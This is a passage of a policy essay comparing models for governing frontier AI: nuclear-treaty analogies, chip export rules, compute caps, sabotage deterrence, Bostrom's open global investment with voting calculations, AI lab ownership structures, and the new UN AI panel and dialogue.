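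Inspections also offer a good explanation of how the treaty could work, because they make cheating riskier and reassure each member that its neighbours aren't building bombs. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. However, North Korea began its programme as a member and left before testing a weapon.

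Alliances explain some of the most important cases better than the treaty does. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built bombs, but each had an American promise of protection backed by nuclear weapons. The United States also pressured South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* warns that allies might reconsider their decision not to build bombs if the United States cut its commitments abruptly. They would have little reason to do so if the treaty were what restrained them.

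Deterrence gave the five recognized nuclear powers a reason to keep their weapons, and it gave India and Pakistan, each facing a nuclear-armed rival, a reason to get them. The treaty probably had the most effect on undecided countries and the least on those that feared for their survival. An AI treaty that denied countries their own frontier models would need an equivalent of the American security guarantee, such as reliable access to the models and help against AI-enabled attacks, because otherwise the countries with the most to fear would be the first to break it.

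### A chip agreement modelled on the treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted in July 2025) contains the most detailed plan of this kind for AI. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor whether states enforce them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

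The members would first give each advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. Later they would track each change of owner, audit chips at random, and perhaps build in hardware that reveals a chip's location or limits how many other chips it can connect to. Access would depend on the agency's findings only after these steps.

Unlike under the nuclear treaty, a state would qualify by its conduct, so a latecomer could earn the same access as anyone else, and a state that stopped complying could lose it. The suppliers would hold the privileged position. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. It is hard to see who would cut off the United States if it failed an inspection. Taiwan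 and the Netherlands could try, but both depend on American protection.

Belfield assumes that compute will remain the main driver of AI progress. He writes that the case for the agreement becomes much weaker if more compute stops producing better models, if better algorithms replace compute, or if developers can spread training over many small sites. The evidence since then is mixed. The biggest developers still buy chips as fast as they can, but the large American advantage in training compute has produced a lead over China of only months. Compute seems to matter more for reaching the frontier first than for following others there. Even a well-designed bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer with few chips can train on a rival's outputs or download open weights. Withholding chips would therefore delay the spread of powerful AI more than prevent it.

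Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they go out of date. A state can't stockpile enough chips in 2026 to compete in 2031, so the suppliers keep their influence for as long as the state wants newer chips.

Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, anger China, and invite the complaint that it allows some countries what it forbids to others. He thought smuggling was small in scale, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which makes his view hard to maintain. The estimate also suggests that the registry would have to come before the ban.

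### The American export rules

The United States has already tried to limit access to chips by country. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries would each be limited to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

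One of the exceptions directly favoured larger companies. An approved cloud company from the top tier could put up to 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country without counting towards that country's limit. A company with 2 million chips could therefore place 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times the national limit, while one with 200,000 chips could place only 14,000. Because the amount a company could build abroad grew in proportion to the compute it already had, the exception would have helped the largest American companies to own and rent out the compute that other countries use for AI.

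The rule never took effect in practice. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026, when new controls came into force, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| | January 2025 rule | Rules since November 2026 |
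| --- | --- | --- |
| Close allies | Almost no limit | Usually no licence |
| Other countries | National limits for most | Licences for about 45 countries, including those under embargo |
| Embargoed countries | Almost no chips | Licences for chips and for large rentals abroad |

The current rules have no national limits. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, and the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the five added countries if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian firm may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American firm in Malaysia doesn't need. The United Arab Emirates has a similar exception for pre-approved companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

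The more ambitious part covers renting. A data centre anywhere in the world needs permission to use the controlled chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. But the threshold applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of many unlinked sites.

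Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Washington can therefore decide who builds large holdings without asking anyone to sign a treaty, and it can act much faster than 191 parties could. But other countries can't rely on the result, since one administration disowned its predecessor's scheme within four months. A government that can't predict next year's American rules has good reason to pay extra for Chinese chips, or to buy more American ones now than it needs.

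### Racing to beat the date

Suppose governments announce that any state with a million H100 equivalents two years from now will get a permanent right to train frontier models. A state with 600,000 would need 400,000 more. At $40,000 each, including buildings and power, they would cost $16 billion. If the right is worth $50 billion to the state, it will buy them even if they sit idle. Other states will do the same, so the rule will create several new frontier powers even though it was meant to limit their number.

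With a cut-off in the past, buying chips gains nothing. That only works if the date comes as a surprise, though. If *S* is the value of the status, *K* is the cost of qualifying, and *p* is the chance that a future treaty will reward those who have qualified by then, racing pays whenever

*pS* > *K*.

With the same figures, the state should start building once it thinks such a treaty is more than 32 per cent likely. If it could also earn $10 billion by selling use of the new chips to customers, the net cost would fall to $6 billion and a 12 per cent chance would be enough. Years of public treaty talks could start the race even if the final text used an old date.

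A past cutoff date also permanently fixes who holds the privilege. This has done little harm to the accuracy of the nuclear treaty, because all five states still have usable arsenals. It would work badly for compute, because some of the 12 developers that had passed the EU's compute threshold by June 2025 may not be making frontier models in ten years. A treaty that gave those 12 a permanent status would protect some developers that had fallen behind and shut out those that had replaced them.

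Belfield's test of conduct avoids both problems, because a state gains by enforcing safety rules rather than by buying chips before a deadline. Another remedy is to let any special status expire unless the other parties renew it. The nuclear treaty had such a provision until 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

### Would rivals attack a leader?

Even a state with a legal right to build the strongest AI might not be able to use it safely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain control of the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if China believed an American project was about to produce superintelligence, it would try to stop the project, because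 it would otherwise face either domination by the United States or a disaster if the Americans lost control. The United States would do the same to China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could begin with spying and hidden tampering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missiles. Each side knows the other can do this, which should deter both from making the attempt. They think this standoff already exists, and they want states to strengthen it by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments do with uranium.

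In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. The most obvious difference is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, while a state that wants to stop superintelligence has to strike first, against a project whose progress it can only guess at.

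Whether a threat to attack is believable depends heavily on that guess. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival gained dominance, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the attack starts a war in which the state loses 300. The expected loss from war is then 30. If the state thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of success, attacking prevents an expected loss of only 10, so the threat is not believable. It becomes believable when that chance exceeds 60 per cent. If the rival spreads its work over many sites and keeps copies of its models, so that an attack has only a 25 per cent chance of working, attacking is never worthwhile, even if the rival would otherwise be certain to gain dominance.

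The leader therefore gains by hiding its progress and dispersing its data centres, which also makes accidents harder for its own government to notice. A state may also mistake an ordinary training run for a threat and start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan seems most credible for quiet sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny but may only cause delay.

The nuclear record partly supports the critics. Petrovics (2021) warns in *The Right Tool* that judging measures against nuclear programmes only by whether they succeed overlooks the dangerous reactions they can provoke. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

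The attacks also weakened the treaty. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal, complaining of "structural discrimination" and arguing that inspections had helped Iran's enemies choose their targets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. Iran's foreign ministry said in November that it remained a party and no decision had been made. Iran could leave with three months' notice under Article X. The lawmakers have their own reasons for arguing that inspections help enemies choose targets, but any government invited to register its data centres would think of the same risk.

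The bombing did damage Iran's programme and may still have delayed it. Data centres are bigger and easier to find than centrifuges, although rebuilding one takes money more than rare skills. In both cases, the states attacked also had no nuclear weapons. China would take a far greater risk by bombing a data centre in Texas, because the United States has them.

Sabotage would also give countries power that has little to do with how much compute they have. Russia has few AI chips but many hackers and missiles, so it would have something close to a veto over frontier projects, while Brazil or Indonesia would have no veto.

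### One limit for everyone

A limit that applies equally to every state needs no privileged class and gives rivals less reason to attack. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes one in "How to not build AGI", part of *Keep the Future Human*. No AI system could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, including its training, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. MacAskill's plan also sets a limit of 10^27 FLOP but lets its international project exceed it. Aguirre's plan exempts nobody, though governments might adjust the figures.

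The United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence was too dangerous to build. They would then agree on the limit and check it through the few companies that make advanced chips. Aguirre suggests chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission. Inspectors would not need to see the models or the data.

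The speed limit applies to each system, not each owner. If a training run at the limit takes 10 units of compute, developer A, with 40 units, can run four at once and D, with 10, can run one. A can still serve more customers and try more ideas, but it can't use its size to build a more powerful model than D's. The limit reduces the advantage of size without making the developers' compute equal, and makes buying chips to get ahead much less attractive. A's four models could still work together, so the limit would have to cover them as one system.

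Aguirre acknowledges that the limit would get harder to maintain. Faster chips would make smaller clusters subject to it, and better algorithms would let developers do more within it. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, governments would have to cut the limit from 10^27 to about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years to hold abilities steady. Each cut would need a new agreement and would make some existing models illegal.

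The hardware locks could also bring back the inequality that the limit is meant to avoid. American companies design most advanced chips, so an American authority could be the one renewing permissions for everyone's data centres, including China's. Beijing would probably insist on its own chips and locks, or on a system in which neither government alone could switch off the other's machines. If China used its own chips, it would have to let foreign inspectors into its factories, because the Americans could not otherwise know that the chips had locks.

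## Bostrom's open global investment: votes for shareholders

A country with few AI chips could still gain a say over powerful AI by buying shares in the company that builds it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a model in which one or several companies would develop AGI and anyone in the world could invest in them. Their host government would regulate them and promise not to seize them. Votes would depend on equity, as in MacAskill's international project, but both states and private investors could hold them. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he isn't highly confident in it. He wants people to be able to compare it with more radical plans.

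### How the model would work

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp, whose shares trade publicly. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy them. Even rival countries such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Friendly governments could subsidise AGI Corp and keep advanced chips from its competitors, and it could buy those competitors without facing an antitrust case. Bostrom also describes a version with several AGI companies, none of which would get this special treatment, and he doesn't choose between the two.

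The US government could still ban a product or halt work on stronger models. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The government could make this promise more believable by writing it into laws and treaties. AGI Corp could also keep some data centres and copies of its models abroad, where the US would have more trouble seizing them.

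Bostrom gives three reasons for the plan. Courts already know how to enforce property rights, whereas a new international body would have to prove it works. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the company, and rivals who owned shares would have less reason to attack or race against it. The plan also suits the companies and investors who already lead in AI, and needs neither a treaty nor much public money. This last reason is the most persuasive, since MacAskill's project would need nine governments to agree and pay before it could start.

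### Is it less unequal than a national project?

A project owned by the US government would exclude about 95.8 per cent of humanity. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare such a project with open investment. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything.

For the national project, he assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Imagine lining up the world's people from the smallest stake to the largest and plotting the running total. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people, then rises straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, and the Gini coefficient is

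1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

In general, if a fraction *f* of people share everything equally, the coefficient is 1 − *f*.

The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. Nobody has measured it precisely for shares, but Bostrom suggests 0.90 to 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares but only about 35 per cent of all wealth. A coefficient of 0.91 represents the same inequality as a world in which 9 per cent of people share everything equally. Open investment's 9 per cent is better than the national project's 4.2 per cent, but it still leaves out most of the world.

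The result depends heavily on the guess about who owns the shares. Suppose a fifth of humanity owns all of them, with a coefficient of 0.8 among the owners. The coefficient for the whole world is then 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.96, the same as for the national project.

AI shares may also be more concentrated than shares in general. Suppose founders and early investors, a tiny fraction of humanity, hold a share *s* of the company, and the rest is distributed with a coefficient of 0.91. The overall coefficient is then 1 − 0.09 × (1 − *s*), or about 0.94 if they hold 30 per cent. If they hold more than about 53 per cent, ownership is more unequal than in the national project.

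The national figure is also generous, as Bostrom acknowledges. If Americans' stakes in the project had a coefficient of 0.8 among themselves, the world figure would be above 0.99. Taxes on a private company's profits could also benefit people who own no shares, especially if other countries could tax their own shareholders. Open investment would probably spread the money more widely, but the data are too poor to estimate by how much.

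The comparison is much less informative about power. A shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes can win every simple-majority vote, although the coefficient gives the other 49 per cent nearly as much weight. Equal stakes in a national project wouldn't give Americans equal power over it either. During the Manhattan Project, even Vice President Harry Truman didn't know about the atomic bomb until President Roosevelt died.

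Many shareholders also leave their votes to fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this with representative democracy, where citizens also let others decide for them. But citizens each get one vote to choose a representative, while a fund's investors can mostly only move their money elsewhere, which gives richer investors more influence.

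### What share classes do to votes

A company can sell shares in its profits without selling control. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Suppose 1 per cent of all shares are Class C and the rest are Class A. For every 100 shares, the Class C holders have 1,000 votes and everyone else has 99, so Class C has about 91 per cent of the votes.

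If special shares carry *k* votes each and all other shares carry one, the special shareholders have half the votes once they own 1/(*k* + 1) of all shares.

| Votes per special share | Share of the company needed for half the votes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. But he suggests reserving Class B and C shares for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. The United States could offer Class C shares to countries that helped it restrict chip exports. If China could buy only Class A shares and bought 20 per cent of the company, it would get a fifth of the profits but only 1.8 per cent of the votes. If the Class C holders voted together, China's votes would never change a result. This weakens his argument that rivals would have some say over the technology, although they might still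 value the profits.

### Who controls the leading developers

Investors can now buy into more AI developers than when Bostrom wrote his paper. SpaceX, which includes xAI, has gone public, and Anthropic has published a prospectus for a share sale. OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June 2026 but said a listing might be some time away, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. But the five largest American developers are all controlled by founders, a nonprofit or a trust.

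| Company | Who has control |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board. It owned about 26% of the company after the October 2025 reorganisation. |
| Anthropic | Under its prospectus, the seven founders have 50.1% of general shareholder votes, and a trust elects most directors. |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk. Before the merger with xAI, he had about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity. |
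| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half the votes at the end of 2024, with about 6% of the shares. |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes in early 2025, with about 14% of the shares. |

The figures for SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta come from regulatory filings and may have changed since. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's public offering again concentrated power with Musk. OpenAI is still technically under nonprofit control, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*, although the foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen as the company has raised more money.

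Anthropic separates ownership from control most completely. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has created five classes of shares, but only one is for sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has 50.1 per cent of general votes but no claim on profits. They decide how to use it by majority vote, so while all seven remain, any four can win a general shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposes them.

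The founders don't choose most of the board, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace the directors who oversee him. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, this seemingly substantial check on the founders depends partly on whether employees side with them.

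Once most founders had left and their special share was gone, the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once.

Anthropic's founders also can't lose their majority through new share issues, as Zuckerberg could. If Meta doubled its one-vote shares and he bought none, his share of the votes would fall from about 61 to 44 per cent. The Class F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the votes however many shares Anthropic issues, because the founders' votes don't depend on their economic stake (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, but giving it away wouldn't reduce the Class F share's votes.

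A developer that sells shares to pay for chips normally gives up some control. For example, if a company worth $1.5 trillion sold another $300 billion of one-vote shares, the new investors would own a sixth of it. The more outside money a developer needed for compute, the more of the votes it would have to give up. The Class F share removes this effect. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes, so a company that supplied compute in return for those shares would gain no general vote either.

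A reasonable argument for protecting founders from shareholders is that investors may push for an early release when the company wants more time for safety tests. Anthropic warns in its filing that its governance could lead to decisions that reduce the value of its shares. But the same protection would also prevent outside shareholders from outvoting founders who made a reckless decision.

### Would a rival attack its own investment?

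Bostrom argues that a state with shares in an American AGI company would lose money by sabotaging it. In the earlier example, a state stood to lose 100 units if its rival gained dominance. An attack had a 50 per cent chance of preventing that dominance and an expected loss of 30 units, so it made sense only if the rival's chance of success was above 60 per cent.

Now suppose the state owns shares that would be worth 20 units if the project succeeded. The rival's success would then cost it 80 units overall. An attack would make sense only above

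30/(0.5 × 80) = 75 per cent.

If the shares were worth 40 units, the state would never gain by attacking. But if there were a 50 per cent chance that Washington would freeze the shares, shares worth 20 units would have an expected value of only 10, and the threshold would be 67 per cent.

Shares do much less to prevent quiet sabotage. If the expected loss from war is 3, because the attack is small and hard to trace, the threshold rises only from 6 to 7.5 per cent.

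China could afford a large stake. Anthropic expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so a 20 per cent stake would be worth $300 billion, less than a tenth of China's foreign reserves. But money can't easily compensate a government for losing its military security. Bostrom admits that investment on present terms is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own AGI projects. He thinks investment might make them race less urgently, or persuade them to step back if they became convinced that racing was extremely dangerous.

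He also hopes that powerful individuals with shares of their own would oppose an attack. Their opposition seems more useful when leaders are undecided than when they believe their country's survival is at stake. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners and many influential people in both countries stood to lose from it.

The argument may work better between companies. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a market worth 100, and A can raise its chance to 65 per cent by spending 10 on a faster launch. An investor who owns only A gains 15 on average from the 10 spent, but one who owns both companies loses the 10, because any gain for A is a loss for B. Large index funds own both, so they have a financial reason to oppose wasteful races. But the people with the most votes, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, have much of their wealth in one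 company.

### Would foreign shares survive a crisis?

The August 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison between property rights and treaties. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended this cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Even a treaty approved by the Senate offers limited protection, because American courts follow a later act of Congress if the two conflict.

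By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Bostrom therefore thinks that shares may be a safer basis for cooperation than a treaty. A Korean War case that he doesn't mention partly supports him. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them. But the Court ruled against him mainly because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure, so Congress could perhaps have made it legal.

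The Fifth Amendment protects the value of property much better than it protects control. If the US government took over AGI Corp and paid China a fair price of $300 billion for its shares, China would still lose its votes. If AGI then made the company ten times as valuable, China would also miss out on a further $2.7 trillion gain. An investor who mainly wanted money might accept this risk, but a government that bought shares for its own security would lose the control it most wanted.

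Foreign owners have even less protection when their country becomes an enemy. Bostrom acknowledges that American laws allow the government to freeze or seize their assets, though he notes that courts have often reviewed these actions and some owners have received compensation. During the First World War, the United States seized the American business of the German company Bayer and sold it to an American firm. In 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. A rival's shares are therefore least secure in a crisis, when they are supposed to help prevent an attack.

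The government can also restrict foreign owners in peacetime. A US committee reviews foreign investments for security risks and can block large stakes. Companies that do secret defence work may also have to limit their foreign owners' votes. The government would have to relax such rules before China could buy a fifth of a leading AI company and vote with its shares.

One reader objected that property rights are even weaker in China, the next most likely home for a leading AGI company. Bostrom replied that without reliable investor protection, the arrangement wouldn't count as open global investment. In his view, this makes the model less likely in China but not less desirable. His reply is correct by definition, but if Chinese investors could own American developers while Americans couldn't safely own Chinese ones, only China would have a financial reason not to attack.

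### The other objections

The most obvious objection is that poor people can't buy many shares. Bostrom replies that they would have even less influence over an American government project or a privately held company, and that states or charities could buy shares for them. The first point is fair as a comparison with those two options. Buying shares for poor people would help less than it seems, because a fund that buys at the market price pays for the profits investors already expect.

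For example, 1 per cent of a $1.5 trillion company would cost $15 billion, or less than $2 for each person in the world. If the company's value rose tenfold, each person's share would be worth about $18. The fund would also have almost no power if founders held most of the votes. To give poor people a larger benefit, a government could require developers to give away some equity, much as MacAskill's project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing. Existing owners would have to accept a smaller share, so this would be harder to agree on than selling shares to anyone who can pay.

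Another reader objected that the model would reward founders and early investors who had increased the risk of a catastrophe. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when the company was worth $1 billion because he worried about adding to that risk. Bostrom answered that governments should be reluctant to punish people after the fact for investing under the existing rules. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on gains above $1 trillion. This is a good answer about money, but higher taxes wouldn't reduce the number of votes attached to a founder's special shares.

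Other critics fear that profit will lead companies to act against the public interest, or that company leaders will design AI to serve themselves. Bostrom replies that government officials also abuse their positions, and that under his model both the company and the government could stop a dangerous product.

But the company and the government wouldn't decide independently of each other, because both might want a military advantage and the government would collect taxes on the company's profits. Their interests would be even closer if the government became a shareholder. Mint reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was discussing a government stake with the Trump administration. Competition would also make a company's caution less useful, because a rival could release a product that the company had rejected. Bostrom recognises this problem and treats it as an argument for having one leading company,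 or very few.

Government oversight might also be too slow. If AI improves very quickly, Bostrom expects important decisions to depend on the judgement of a few people, because officials won't have time to write new regulations. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company. This would get information to the government faster, but the representatives would need the authority to stop a training run, not just report on it.

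The remaining complaint is that the plan changes too little. One reader asked how it would stop a company, or an AGI acting on its own, from taking over the world. Bostrom says that the government could watch for a company trying to do this, and that a rogue AGI is a danger under every governance model. He intends his model for the period before superintelligence and says it wouldn't suit people who want to stop AGI altogether. These limits are reasonable. But wide ownership is the part of the model closest to present practice, while widely shared votes would require founders to give up special rights that they already have or are creating, and the paper gives them no strong reason to do so.

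## Equal voice: United Nations bodies and public assemblies

Investors must buy a say in an AI company, and the founders may still keep most of the votes. Two other schemes give a say regardless of money or chips. One gives every state equal standing, and the United Nations began applying it to AI in 2026. The other gives every person equal standing, often through a small group chosen by lot to speak for everyone else.

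### What the UN bodies can decide

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and civil society.

Under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), candidates answer an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The first 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent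 International Scientific Panel*.

The 40 members of the UN scientific panel on AI come from 37 countries, so not every state has a seat. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists two members from the United States and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The limit of two members per country matters most for the United States and China, which could otherwise supply most of the experts.

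Neither body can issue binding orders, and neither may address military AI. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, where the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

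### The first year

The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. But when it met to appoint the panel on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointment passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

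If votes had been weighted by compute, the United States could have blocked the appointments alone. With one vote per country, it lost by 115 votes, but the result didn't require it to do anything.

In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the panel warned that many countries can't evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel could be useful to these countries, even without any power to decide, if its later reports help them evaluate such systems.

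The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. By either count, far more governments took part than in any agreement among AI developers.

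In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and similar needs. Most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). EJIL: Talk! reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not. It describes access to AI as the subject most likely to produce commitments. If a majority of states could pass rules in the Dialogue, they might therefore start with help for countries that have little compute and turn to limits on frontier models later.

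The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, including AI's promise for development and the harm done by gaps in computing power and skills, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Few governments would object to either point. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) thinks that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was blunter. Asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules, she said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

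The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the co-chairs. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has practically no AI chips, will therefore help choose the topics. It would be very unlikely to have that role in a body weighted by compute.

### The American and Chinese responses

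The United States objects to international governance of AI in general, not only to equal votes. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, complained in February that the Dialogue and similar forums maintained an "atmosphere of fear", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. In September he told the UN Security Council that Washington "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports. He urged each country to regulate for itself. A compute-weighted body that could bind the United States would probably meet the same objection, though an American veto would soften it.

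China has been much friendlier to a UN role. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that its ambassador in Geneva called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose oversight within the UN. Later in July, China hosted its own governance meeting in Shanghai, and the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power".

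China gives up little by supporting equal votes. It would be heavily outvoted under a compute rule, and it can expect support from many developing countries at the UN. Its position also hasn't been tested, because neither UN body can inspect a Chinese data centre or stop a Chinese training run.

An equal seat at the UN doesn't give a country any chips. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN process cannot counter American and Chinese dominance, but can strengthen other countries' collective position, for example through shared safety standards. McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026) is more critical. It argues that the UN's goal of spreading AI quickly in poorer countries depends on private investment, and so may make those countries more dependent on the same few companies. This criticism seems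 right about ownership, but a country that goes without AI to avoid depending on foreign companies also gives up the benefits.

Large companies also take part through a UN commission on expanding access to AI, launched after the Dialogue. Its members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or universities. The commission has no regulatory power, but it shows that equal standing in one UN forum doesn't prevent size from mattering in another.

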